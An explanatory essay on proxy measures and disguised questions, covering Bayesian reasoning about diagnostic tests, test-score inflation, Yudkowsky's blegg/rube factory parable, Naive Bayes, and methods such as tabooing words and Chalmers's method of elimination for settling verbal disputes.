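# Proxy measures and disguised queries: when a test answers a different question from the one that matters

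## What a test says and what we want to know

A proxy measure is a quantity that people measure because they cannot easily observe the thing they care about. Schools use exam scores to judge learning, doctors use blood tests to diagnose illness, and firms use quarterly figures to judge managers. Even an accurate measurement of a proxy can lead to a wrong conclusion, because the proxy may differ from what the user wants to know. Medical researchers, psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have all worked on this problem, often under different names.

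Suppose a disease affects 1% of a population, and a test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of the people who don't. Someone who tests positive wants to know how likely they are to be sick, which the 90% detection rate doesn't measure. That probability is 8.3%.

Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or one in twelve, have the disease.

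The general formula behind this count is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Write P(sick | positive) for the probability that a person is sick, given a positive result. There are two ways to work out what share of the population is both sick and positive: start from the sick and take the fraction who test positive, or start from the positives and take the fraction who are sick. Both must give the same number:

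P(positive | sick) × P(sick) = P(sick | positive) × P(positive)

Dividing both sides by P(positive) gives the rule:

P(sick | positive) = P(positive | sick) × P(sick) / P(positive)

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator adds the positives among the healthy, 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, to those among the sick, for a total of 0.108. Dividing 0.009 by 0.108 gives about 0.083.

Odds make the test's contribution easier to see. Before the test, the odds of being sick are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. That is a substantial increase, but the odds are still low because they started so low.

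In medicine, the 90% is called the test's sensitivity, the 8.3% its positive predictive value, and the 1% the prevalence or base rate. Specificity is the share of healthy people who correctly test negative, here also 90%. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. When 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, 2.0% of positive results are correct. When 1,000 in 10,000 carry it, 81.6% are. The test kit is the same in both cases, so answering the patient's question also requires knowing how common the virus is among the people being tested.

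Doctors confuse the two questions too. In the best-known report, an informal one from 1982 recounted in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, David Eddy gave physicians a mammography problem with a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 79% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. Of 100 physicians, 95 put the chance of cancer after a positive result between 70% and 80%. Bayes' rule gives 7.7%. Hefter and colleagues set eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The physicians did not do detectably better than the students. The online sample was small, and half the problems asked for the exact percentage, so some of the errors may be arithmetic slips. Still, the estimates Eddy collected are close to the test's sensitivity, as one would expect if the physicians were answering the wrong question.

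Stating a problem in counts of people rather than percentages seems to help. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, tested 577 medical students before and after an hour's training. Before it, about a third solved a problem stated in percentages (about poisonous mushrooms) and 68% solved one stated in counts (about men in a choir). The choir problem also needs fewer steps, so the format may not explain the whole difference. After the training, the figures rose to 64% and 89%.

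### Target, proxy and reference measure

The target property is what we want to know or bring about. In the worked case, it is whether this person has the disease. The proxy is the measurable quantity we use in its place, which here is the test result.

School exams have a target that is harder to define. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, calls exam scores proxies for fuller measures of achievement that are almost never available. Some of the goals of schooling, such as motivation to learn or the ability to work in groups, are hard to measure with a large standardised test. Even for the goals that can be tested, an exam covers only a small sample of what students are meant to learn. Koretz gives the example of an employer who wants to compare the vocabularies of job applicants. The employer can't test every word they know, so he picks 40. If the words are neither so rare that everyone fails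 nor so common that everyone passes, 40 will rank the applicants reasonably well.

A test also measures what a pupil can do at the time, when we may want to know what they will still be able to do later. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of psychological research, defines learning as a relatively permanent change in understanding and skill. During a course, a teacher can observe only performance, which the review describes as an often unreliable index of that change. A pupil who answers a question correctly on Friday may not be able to answer it a year later.

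To find out how good a proxy is, we compare it with a reference measure, which is a costly but trusted measurement of the target property. Medical researchers call theirs a reference standard, and *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains that they estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its results with that standard. The 90% in the worked case could only have come from such a study, in which researchers had a better way of finding out who was ill.

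For American school exams, the nearest equivalent is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). States use their own annual tests to hold schools to account. NAEP tests only a sample of students and reports results for states and large urban districts, so a single school has little to gain by preparing for it. reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared two-year changes on the two kinds of test between 2009 and 2024. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more per two years than NAEP scores did. (A standard deviation is the usual yardstick for how widely scores spread.)

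NAEP is an imperfect reference measure. Its samples are small enough that, by the same paper's estimate, only about 45% of the variation among states in its two-year changes reflects real change, and the rest is noise. It is also still a test, and so another proxy for learning. When we define a reference measure as one that is "trusted", we therefore have to mean trusted for a particular purpose. NAEP is trusted here because it is fairly free of the pressure that schools put on state scores.

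### Correlation and screening off

A proxy works because it is correlated with its target. Two quantities are correlated when knowing one helps predict the other. Tall people tend to have large feet, so shoe size is some evidence about height, although many tall people have small feet. Statisticians often express the strength of a correlation as a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means that the two quantities rise together in an exact straight line. After correcting for noise, reardon and colleagues put the correlation between state test and NAEP trends at 0.74 to 0.83. That is high, but a state can still improve on one test and not on the other.

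Correlation alone doesn't reveal why two things go together, and for that a second idea is useful. A screens off B from C when, once A is known, learning B tells you nothing more about C. The everyday case is a barometer. A falling needle is a good sign of a coming storm. But the needle falls because the air pressure falls, and the pressure is also what brings the storm. To someone who already knows the pressure, the needle is no further help:

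P(storm | pressure and needle) = P(storm | pressure)

So pressure screens off the needle from the storm. In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach built a general principle on cases like this. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states roughly that when two simultaneous events are correlated, they have an earlier common cause that screens off the correlation. The entry adds that the principle needs modifying, but it fits the barometer well enough.

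In discussing the barometer as a problem for theories of causation, Papineau (1978) specifies that the needle falls and "it hasn't been fiddled with". A falling needle is correlated with storms and can be used to forecast them well, but pushing the needle down with a finger lowers the reading without causing a storm.

Once a definitive examination has settled whether a patient has the disease, it screens off the earlier test result, which adds nothing more on that point. When the reference measure is noisy, the proxy can still add information. In the model that reardon and colleagues fitted to the years from 2015, the observed NAEP change has a correlation of 0.67 with the true NAEP change, and an estimate that also uses the state test reaches 0.75. The high-stakes state score carries information that the low-stakes NAEP score lacks, so it is worth using despite its upward drift.

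### Why people use proxies anyway

Often there is no choice but to use a proxy, sometimes because the target lies in the future. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept a paper, but *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that nobody has that information at the time, and universities that hire based on publication records cannot wait for it either.

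The target may also be something we can observe, but not routinely. According to *Checklists to improve the quality of the orthopaedic literature*, the "gold standard" for a diagnosis is typically impractical in ordinary clinical encounters, which is why researchers look for simpler tests. Other targets can't be observed directly at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives "academic success" and "quality of care" as examples of latent constructs, properties that we can only infer from other things.

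A proxy can be weak on the question people first ask of it and very useful on another. A positive result from the earlier test is a poor basis for telling someone that they are ill, because only 8.3% of people who test positive have the disease. But the test sorts 1,000 people into 108 positives, 9 of them ill, and 892 negatives, one of them ill. A clinic that can afford only about a hundred definitive examinations can examine the positives and find nine of the ten cases. A negative result also lowers a person's chance of having the disease from 1 in 100 to 1 in 892.

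### Three ways to miss

The question "How good is this test?" is ambiguous, because the correct answer is 90% for a laboratory comparing test kits and 8.3% for a patient. A more accurate test would not remove the ambiguity; someone has to say what they want to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, made the same point about words in *Disguised Queries* (2008). He uses the term "disguised query" for a question about whether a thing belongs to a category when it stands in for another question that the asker has not named. Koretz makes a similar point about exams. In his account, only the conclusions people draw from scores can be valid, not the test itself. A good statistics exam may be strong evidence that a student has mastered basic statistics but weak evidence of how well they know mathematics in general.

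In other cases the question is clear but the measure does not track the target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls this "proxy-construct mismatch", and its examples are graduation as a stand-in for academic success and hospital readmission as a stand-in for quality of care. A patient can return to hospital after excellent treatment or stay away after poor treatment. Repeating the measurement won't expose this problem. Koretz separates reliability, which is consistency from one measurement to the next, from accuracy, and his example is a bathroom scale that always reads too high. The scale would pass any test of consistency, but comparing it with a reference measure, such as a second scale that one has reason to trust, would expose the error.

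Some measures track the target well until people act on them. Koretz returns to the 40-word vocabulary test and imagines someone stopping every applicant on the way in to teach them the 40 words. Nearly all of them now score highly, whatever their vocabularies, and those who paid attention to the lesson beat those who know more words. The test had no flaw, but its scores stopped representing the rest of the applicants' vocabulary because someone taught them the tested words. This is a simple Goodhart effect, in which optimising a proxy weakens or destroys its relation to the target.

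Something similar seems to happen in real schools. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found that gains on high-stakes state exams were larger than gains on NAEP in several American states, including some with quite different testing systems. The 0.05 standard deviations in *Two Watches* are a more recent measurement of the same gap. It is unclear how much of the gap is inflation, since the state tests and NAEP cover somewhat different material and a school may have taught the state's curriculum better. Reardon and colleagues describe the gap and leave its causes to later work.

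Whether a measure never tracked its target or stopped tracking it matters most for deciding when to check it. If it never tracked the target, a comparison with a reference measure can reveal the mismatch before anyone relies on the proxy. But the 40-word test would have passed that comparison just before the lessons began, so when people have a reason to raise the score, someone has to repeat the comparison after they start trying.

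## Yudkowsky's factory: the question behind "is it a blegg?"

*Disguised Queries*, which Yudkowsky published in February 2008, is the eighth of 28 essays in *A Human’s Guide to Words*, a series about how people form categories and how arguments over words go wrong. Most of the essay is a story about a new factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Susan, the senior sorter, explains that the blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and the red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs also have fur, flex slightly to the touch and are opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent.

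Then a purple egg arrives. By Susan's definition it isn't a blegg, because it isn't blue, but it has the fur, flexibility and opacity of one. Susan says to put it in the blegg bin, since a few colour defects are expected. The worker asks why anyone sorts the objects at all, and Susan replies, circularly, that they would otherwise be all mixed up. The worker then asks what Susan would do with an orange sphere that had fur, let light through and waved green tentacles. Susan guesses that they would take it to the sorting scanner, which shows which bin an object should go in. Susan finally mentions that bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, both of which have industrial uses.

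So the target property is the metal inside. Colour, shape and fur are proxies for it, and the scanner is the reference measure.

Defining a blegg as an object that contains vanadium doesn't fit Susan's use of the word, because she also calls some objects without vanadium bleggs. About 98% of ordinary bleggs (blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque) contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. The share containing vanadium is 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones.

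Philosophers have long proposed definitions and run into exceptions. In *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, the summary that closes the series, Yudkowsky retells the story of Plato's Academy defining a human as a "featherless biped". Diogenes produced a plucked chicken, and the Platonists added "with broad nails". Some critics say that the series repackages older philosophy. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) replies that Yudkowsky cites several of his forerunners, including the pragmatists William James and Charles Peirce. Reason also grants that Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of "family resemblance" anticipates some of the arguments. The factory is still a useful example because its numbers make the argument easy to check.

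### Why a palladium egg should still glow

Suppose the worker scans an ordinary-looking blue egg and finds palladium. The egg goes in the rube bin, and nothing else the worker could learn about it would change where it goes. It might then seem natural to call the egg a rube.

But nearly all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and almost no rubes do. Yudkowsky also stipulates that blue eggs containing palladium glow about as often as those containing vanadium. So anyone who wants to know whether a blue egg containing palladium will glow should expect it to, as with an ordinary blegg.

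Vanadium and glowing can go together on the belt as a whole even if metal makes no difference to whether an egg or a cube glows. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 eggs and 1,000 cubes come down the belt. Of the eggs, 980 contain vanadium and 20 contain palladium, and for the cubes the numbers are reversed. Whichever metal they contain, 95% of the eggs and 5% of the cubes glow. Among the 1,000 objects with palladium, 19 of the 20 eggs and 49 of the 980 cubes glow, for a total of 68, or about 7%. Someone who knows only that an object contains palladium should therefore put the chance of a glow at about 7%, but should raise it to 95% on seeing that the object is a blue furred egg.

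In the notation used earlier for the barometer:

P(glow | ordinary blegg and palladium) = P(glow | ordinary blegg)

Once the worker has seen the egg's visible features, the scanner's reading of its metal doesn't further help predict whether the egg will glow, although the reading still determines which bin the egg goes in.

### The argument, claim by claim

Yudkowsky tells this as a story and doesn't number any premises, but the reasoning comes to roughly this:

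1. A category word summarises features that tend to occur together.
2. Different decisions depend on different features.
3. So "is it a blegg?" has no single answer until someone names the decision.
4. Once someone knows every feature of the object, there is nothing left to ask.

The case for treating category words as summaries comes from an earlier essay in the series, *Words as Hidden Inferences*. Yudkowsky imagines reaching into a sealed barrel and pulling out 11 eggs, all blue, and 8 cubes, all red. The next object feels like an egg. Guessing that it is blue would be reasonable, though 19 objects are a small sample. But someone who has started calling the eggs "bleggs" may think "it's a blegg" without noticing that they are guessing.

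Yudkowsky's other example is Socrates. If mortality were part of the definition of "human", nobody could have classified Socrates as human until he died. But Aristotle classified living people as human by their faces and bodies, and inferred from this that they would die.

This seems right for words like "human", "tiger" and "blegg", but it doesn't cover every word. Whether 14 is even follows from a definition, and the answer is the same whatever anyone plans to do with it. Yudkowsky's invented word "wiggin" is another exception. It means a person with green eyes and black hair, and he supposes that these features are unrelated to each other and to anything else, so hearing that someone is a wiggin would reveal nothing beyond the definition. The argument is about words for clusters of features, which include most of the categories that people quarrel over.

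### What a scan is worth

Suppose that putting an egg in the wrong bin costs $100, a scan costs $4, and the scanner is always right. A worker who skips the scan puts every egg in the blegg bin, which costs $100 whenever an egg contains palladium. The average cost of skipping the scan is therefore $100 per egg multiplied by the chance that an egg contains palladium.

| Kind of egg | Chance of palladium | Average cost of skipping the scan | Average gain from a $4 scan |
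|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | $2 | −$2 |
| Purple | 5% | $5 | $1 |
| Hard | 8% | $8 | $4 |

The worker should scan the purple eggs and the hard eggs but not the ordinary ones. Susan would call all three kinds bleggs, and she would be right by the factory's usage, but that doesn't tell the worker which ones to scan. The worker needs to know whether an egg's chance of containing palladium is above 4%, the point at which a $4 scan pays for itself.

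The cut-off depends on the costs. The cut-off would rise to 10% if a mistake cost only $40, making no egg worth scanning, and fall to about 1.3% if a mistake cost $300, making every egg worth scanning. The scanner's accuracy matters too. If it gave the wrong reading 1% of the time, scanning a purple egg would cut the average loss from $5 to $1, and the $4 saved would only cover the cost of the scan.

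Now suppose the worker wants ordinary blue eggs to light a dark staircase. A scan is useless here, because the metal doesn't affect whether an egg of this kind glows. The worker should switch off the lights and see which eggs glow.

### When the word has no single answer

For an ordinary egg with vanadium inside, the answer is the same for all of these decisions. It goes in the blegg bin, it will probably glow, and Susan can say "yes, it's a blegg" without asking why anyone wants to know. The question has a single answer for typical objects, which is a large part of why category words are useful. It has no single answer when an object has some of the usual blegg features but not others. For the palladium egg, the answer is no if the worker is choosing a bin and yes if the worker is predicting a glow.

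Yudkowsky gives a more familiar case in *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, asking whether Barney, a baby boy, is a "man". He should count as one if the question is whether hemlock would poison him, since hemlock poisons babies as well as adults, but not if the question is whether he would make a good husband. Someone who settles whether Barney is really a man before saying which question is at issue could use the answer for the wrong purpose.

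Both questions are easy to see with Barney, but the real one can be harder to find in a heated argument. *Disguised Queries* gives the example of the dispute over whether atheism is a "religion". Some people argue that it is, on the grounds that it states beliefs about God. Yudkowsky thinks they are really trying to show something else, perhaps that atheists reason no better than religious believers, or that atheism is no less likely than religion to lead to violence. Someone could test these claims by collecting evidence on how people think and behave. Looking up "religion" in a dictionary would not provide that evidence, because a dictionary records how people use the word.

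This is a guess about what other people mean, and Yudkowsky marks it as one with "I think". They could have other questions in mind. If a country exempts religions from tax, the question may be whether an atheist organisation has to pay, and then one should look up the legal definition of "religion". That fits the general argument well enough, since the definition matters because a decision depends on it. It fits less well with the advice in *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong* that nobody should bring a dictionary into "any argument ever", because people who have to apply laws and contracts need to know what the words in them mean.

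A new worker may also ask "is it a blegg?" only to learn what to call the object so that Susan will understand. This is a real question about how people in the factory speak, and Susan can answer it for the purple egg without knowing anything about vanadium. Yudkowsky allows for this, and warns against departing from common usage without a reason. So when he writes that without some query behind the question "you'd have no reason to care", "query" has to include questions about usage.

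Later in the series Yudkowsky recommends restating such disputes without the contested word.

### Why a question seems to be left over

Suppose the worker has now examined the palladium egg completely. It is blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque, it contains palladium, and it glows in the dark. The worker knows every fact that "is it a blegg?" could have stood for, but many people would still feel inclined to ask whether it is really a blegg.

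In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky compares this to the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes because the tree sends vibrations through the air, and another says no because nobody has the experience of hearing. They agree on both facts, so they don't disagree about anything that happened in the forest. Vibrations and hearing nearly always occur together, so one word usually works for both, but the deserted forest is a rare case where only the vibrations occur. Yudkowsky also gives the example of Pluto, which people still argue about calling a planet even though astronomers know its position, path, shape and mass.

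Yudkowsky's explanation uses two diagrams from *Neural Categories*, the essay published the day after the factory story. Each diagram shows a simple neural network, a set of linked units in which the activity of one unit raises or lowers the activity of others. The networks include only five features: colour, shape, texture, glow and the metal inside.

In Network 1, each feature has a unit, and every pair of units is linked. The network learns by a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the link between two units that are often active together. After many bleggs and rubes, blue has strong links to fur, egg shape and vanadium. Suppose the network is then given a reddish-purple egg with fur, whose glow and metal nobody has checked. The colour unit pushes the glow and metal units towards their rube values, while the shape and texture units push them towards their blegg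 values. Activity passes back and forth until the glow and metal units settle strongly on the blegg side. The network has predicted that the egg will glow and contains vanadium, without having any unit for "blegg".

Network 2 has the same five units, but no links between them. Each connects only to a sixth unit in the middle, which stands for the category. Activity flows from the observed features to the category unit, and then out to the unobserved features. The purple egg's shape and fur activate the category unit, which activates glow and vanadium.

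Network 2 has practical advantages. It answers in one pass, whereas Network 1 can take a long time to settle or never settle. Network 1 can also count the same evidence twice, because activating the node for "glows" raises the activation of the node for "contains vanadium", which in turn raises the activation of "glows". With N features, Network 1 needs N(N − 1)/2 links and Network 2 needs N. For five features that is 10 links against 5, but for a hundred it is 4,950 against 100.

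Once all five features of the palladium egg are known, every unit in Network 1 has a fixed value and nothing is left to work out. In Network 2, the category unit in the middle can still vary, because no observation sets it directly. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains work more like Network 2, and that this is why the question "is it a blegg?" seems to remain. People experience the category unit as an undiscovered fact about the egg, rather than as part of how their own brains work.

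Yudkowsky says that neither network is biologically realistic. He calls it a "fair guess" that the brain is closer to Network 2, based on speed and economy, but offers no experiment to test this. Not everyone seems to have the feeling, either. One early reader reported that the debate over Pluto had always seemed close to nonsense. The explanation may still be right for many people, but the claim that no fact about the egg is left to find doesn't depend on it. That claim follows from the list of features being complete.

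Outside the factory, it is harder to know whether the list of features is complete. Yudkowsky invented the egg and can say what all its features are. Nobody has a full list for Pluto, and its position, path, shape and mass aren't all that matters. The definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006 also requires a body to have cleared other objects from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Someone who knew the four facts Yudkowsky mentions could still sensibly have asked whether Pluto had done this. So a feeling that something is left over might be a quirk of the brain or a sign of a feature that nobody has checked. One way to tell is to ask what observation would settle the matter. If there is one, the question is still open. Otherwise, people only have to choose how to use the word, and they can have good or bad reasons for where they draw the category.

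### What the category unit assumes

Network 2 needs fewer links because it connects the features only through the category. Readers of the essays soon objected that this requires a strong assumption, that the features are independent of each other once the category is known. Yudkowsky agreed that the network makes this assumption. *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* explains that, with the right kind of units, the network is mathematically equivalent to a standard statistical method called Naive Bayes.

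The example there is the category "human". Speaking a language, wearing clothes, having ten digits, having red blood and being vulnerable to hemlock all go together. Learning that a thing speaks Chinese makes it much more likely that it wears clothes, if until then it might have been an apple or a rock. But suppose we already know that the thing is human. Naive Bayes then assumes, for instance, that

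P(speaks | wears clothes, has ten digits and is human) = P(speaks | human)

Being human screens off each feature from the others, meaning that once we know someone is human, learning about one feature doesn't help us predict the rest. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred lost a finger in an accident but is no more likely than anyone else to be a nudist.

The method is called "naive" because the assumption usually isn't quite true. Barney the baby is a good counterexample, although Yudkowsky uses him to illustrate the method. Barney can't talk yet. Even once we know he is human, that is evidence that he is very young, and so that he can't walk and wouldn't make a good husband.

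Susan's figures are also inconsistent with the assumption, if she is right that the purple egg is a blegg. If knowing that an egg is a blegg made its colour irrelevant to its metal content, purple bleggs would contain vanadium as often as blue ones, and they don't. Network 2 could allow for this by treating a purple egg as slightly less certain to be a blegg. But it would then also have to give purple eggs a slightly lower chance of glowing, and nothing in the story shows whether they glow less often.

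Network 1 can represent some exceptions better. Suppose red objects never glow, but red objects with fur usually have all the other features of a blegg. Network 1 can represent this with a strong negative link from red to glow and stronger positive links from fur to everything else. Neither network can easily represent a case in which sea-blue colour and spherical shape each indicate vanadium separately but always indicate palladium together. Yudkowsky suspects that people have similar blind spots. If sea-blue eggs never glowed, a worker who saw twenty of them in a dark room would probably notice, but not if they were scattered among a hundred other objects.

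Naive Bayes often works well despite this. Yudkowsky explains this partly by the common cause that many categories' features share, as a cat's fur, claws and whiskers all come from its DNA. The method can also get the category right when its probabilities are wrong, because it only has to rank the right category first. A program that sorts film reviews by subject may count "James" and "Bond" as separate evidence, even though the first makes the second much more likely. It will be too confident that the review is about a spy film, but it will usually be correct.

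Whether that is good enough again depends on the decision. Suppose an egg arrives that is both purple and hard, a combination for which Susan has no figure. The odds of palladium against vanadium are 2 to 98 for an ordinary egg. For a purple one they are 5 to 95, about 2.6 times as high, and for a hard one 8 to 92, about 4.3 times as high. If colour and hardness are independent once the metal is known, the worker can multiply the ordinary odds by both numbers:

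2/98 × 2.6 × 4.3 ≈ 0.22

This corresponds to an 18% chance of palladium. But a single fault might make eggs both purple and hard. The colour may then add nothing to what the hardness has already shown, which would leave the chance at about 8%.

Whether the chance of palladium is 8% or 18%, vanadium is much more likely, so without a scan the egg goes in the blegg bin. A $4 scan is worth buying at either figure, but a $10 scan is worth buying only at 18%. Calling the egg a blegg won't show which figure is right. The quickest way to find out would be to scan a batch of purple, hard eggs and count how many contain palladium.

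## How to find the question behind a disputed word

In the factory, Susan could eventually tell the worker what the bins were for. People who argue about a word usually have nobody like Susan to ask, and they may not know what question they want answered. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), a later essay in the same series, Yudkowsky suggests looking for that question by no longer using the word and seeing what they still disagree about.

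The name comes from Taboo, a Hasbro party game in which a player gets a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. For "baseball", the player might have to avoid "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base". Yudkowsky describes it as whacking a spheroid with a long wooden cylinder and then running between four safe positions.

Yudkowsky returns to the dispute about the falling tree and bars the two people, Albert and Barry, from saying "sound". One then talks about vibrations and the other about hearing, and each can accept what the other says. If they start to argue about "vibrations", they can give up that word too and talk about pressure waves, and if necessary write out the equation for a wave.

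Giving up a word can also reveal a disagreement. Suppose Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to survive. They might not notice that they disagree if both call Socrates "human" but mean different things by it. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. If those futurists had to describe what they expect to see without using words like "computers" and "think", they might describe quite different things.

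Yudkowsky advises people to restate their disagreement without the disputed word, rather than start by defining it. If Albert and Barry disagree about whether people have free will, they could discuss definitions of it at great length. Yudkowsky would have them describe what people do or don't have without saying "free will", "choose", "act", "decide", "determined", "responsible" or any synonym. They shouldn't invent a new word either, since it could hide the same confusion. Yudkowsky says this takes more effort than defining terms and works much better, but the essay supports this only with a few invented conversations.

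### The method of elimination

The philosopher David Chalmers describes much the same technique in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), where he calls it the "method of elimination" and takes more care over what its results mean. He calls a dispute over a sentence "broadly verbal" when the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means, and their dispute arises wholly from that disagreement.

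The definition includes the word "broadly" to cover cases like one from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson, which Cohnitz (2020) repeats in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a native German speaker, replies that there are far fewer. They don't disagree about how many people there are, but Guido thinks that the English word "billion" means a million million, as the German word *Billion* does. Because he intends to speak ordinary English, his sentence contradicts Fozzy's and is false. A narrower definition that required them to be making claims about different things would miss this case.

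The method has three steps:

1. Stop using the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement has to be part of the original one, and it can't itself be merely about a word.
3. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If they can't, it was wholly verbal, with one important exception.

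Chalmers offers a rough test of whether the new disagreement is part of the old one. It is if reasonable parties who came to agree that the new sentence is true would also agree that the original is true, and would agree that the original is false if they came to agree that the new one is false. Disagreements that matter only because they affect the meaning of the word don't count. For example, two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should use words in the way most useful to science, but this second disagreement doesn't count because it affects the first only through the meaning of "planet".

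Chalmers's lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, contrast the question of whether Pluto is a planet with the question of whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy. People who come to agree on what "planet" means will agree about Pluto, but people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about Oswald. Those who do will also disagree if they drop the word "killed" and ask whether Oswald fired the shots that hit Kennedy.

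A well-known verbal dispute in philosophy comes from William James's lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). On a camping trip, James came back from a walk to find the party in a "ferocious metaphysical dispute" about an imagined squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the other side runs round the tree to see it. The squirrel moves just as fast in the opposite direction, keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, but does he go round the squirrel?

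Suppose the campers stop saying "go round" and describe where the man is. They all agree that he passes from the north of the squirrel to the east, then the south, then the west, and back to the north. They also agree that he doesn't pass from the squirrel's front to its right, then behind it, then to its left, because he and the squirrel both face the trunk the whole time. Nobody can name any other fact about the man, the squirrel or the tree on which they disagree, so the dispute was wholly verbal. A camper might still have a practical question, but it can be answered without deciding what "go round" means. For example, if the man trails a rope behind him, the squirrel will end up inside the loop, and if he wants to see the squirrel's back, running round the tree won't help.

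James ended the argument by separating two meanings of the phrase. Separating meanings is harder when nobody can say exactly what they mean. In *Moby-Dick*, the narrator Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish but grants that it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers points out that Ishmael need not disagree with the biologist Linnaeus over any fact about whales, even if neither has a clear definition of "fish". They can stop using the word without first defining it.

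When people offer rival definitions, he suggests giving each its own label. In the free will debate, one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom-1), and another as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom-2). The two may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, which is a clearer question to argue about. But if they agree that freedom-1 is enough for a limited kind of responsibility and that freedom-2 would be more valuable if anyone had it, their dispute was about the word. Whether the free will debate is verbal therefore depends on who is debating.

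Yudkowsky's list of forbidden words includes "responsible", so Albert and Barry couldn't stop where these philosophers do. Chalmers lets the parties give up "responsibility" as well and start again if they suspect that the word is causing trouble.

Chalmers treats the question of whether freedom-1 or freedom-2 is *really* freedom as one about how people use the word. Linguists and psychologists can study that, he says, but the answer won't reveal anything more about the two abilities. He would rather ask what role we want freedom to play, such as justifying punishment, and then look for something that can play it. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to look for the query behind the category.

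### Is obesity a disease?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, applied the lesson of the factory to arguments about whether conditions such as obesity and alcoholism are real diseases. In his invented case, an obese woman asks for advice. Her husband tells her to eat less and go to the gym. Her doctor says that obesity is mostly genetic, and recommends a diet pill and a consultation with a surgeon. The husband thinks the doctor is making excuses for her, and the doctor thinks the husband doesn't understand what causes obesity. People tend to side with the doctor if they regard obesity as a disease, and with the husband if they don't.

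Alexander lists six features that we expect a disease to have. Cancer has all of them, but obesity doesn't.

| Feature of a typical disease | Does obesity have it? |
|---|---|
| Its cause is biological, such as a virus or a gene | Arguably |
| It is involuntary, and free will has no effect on it | Hard to argue |
| It is rare | Hard to argue |
| It is unpleasant, and people want to be rid of it | Arguably |
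| People either clearly have it or clearly don't | Hard to argue |
| Doctors treat it with drugs, radiation and the like | Arguably |

Someone who has filled in the table knows how obesity resembles cancer and how it differs. There is no further fact about whether obesity is really a disease, just as there was none about the palladium egg. But people keep arguing, and Alexander thinks this is because they use the word "disease" to decide whether Sandy deserves sympathy or condemnation, and whether she may seek medical treatment without others calling it a quick fix.

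Alexander's answer about sympathy starts from determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people choose. In his view laziness is as biological as cancer, so we can't sort conditions into those that biology causes and those that people freely choose. But conditions do differ in how they respond to other people. Shouting might get a lazy person to work, but it won't cure cancer. Alexander is also a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results. He concludes that we should condemn people for a condition only if this reduces the condition enough to justify the hurt feelings. For obesity, the answer may depend on the person, who condemns them and what other treatments exist.

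Alexander sees no reason to deny people any treatment that works. Drugs can be expensive, have side effects or cause dependence, but these are reasons for caution in treating cancer too. Some people object that an easy cure would stop patients from learning responsibility. Alexander replies that nobody would get schoolchildren addicted to heroin so that they could learn responsibility by quitting.

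Now suppose the husband and the doctor fill in the table the same way and agree, from the evidence, that nagging has no effect on Sandy's weight. By Alexander's rule, the husband should stop nagging. But he may believe that people deserve criticism for bad choices whether or not it does any good. He and the doctor then still disagree about whether Sandy deserves blame for her weight, a question that doesn't contain the word "disease". Giving up the word has shown that part of their dispute is moral rather than verbal, but hasn't settled that part. Alexander settles it by assuming a view of blame that, as he acknowledges, most people would reject.

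Alexander's replacement question may also differ from the one the husband wanted to ask. "Would condemnation reduce obesity?" is easier to study than "Is it her own fault?", and it is the right question for a consequentialist deciding how to treat Sandy. But for the husband it is at best a proxy, and he could fairly complain that Alexander has answered a different question.

The method still helps here, because it separates the decision about sympathy from the decision about treatment. The husband can blame Sandy and still think she should have the surgery. While they were arguing about "disease", he may have felt that he had to oppose both sympathy and treatment.

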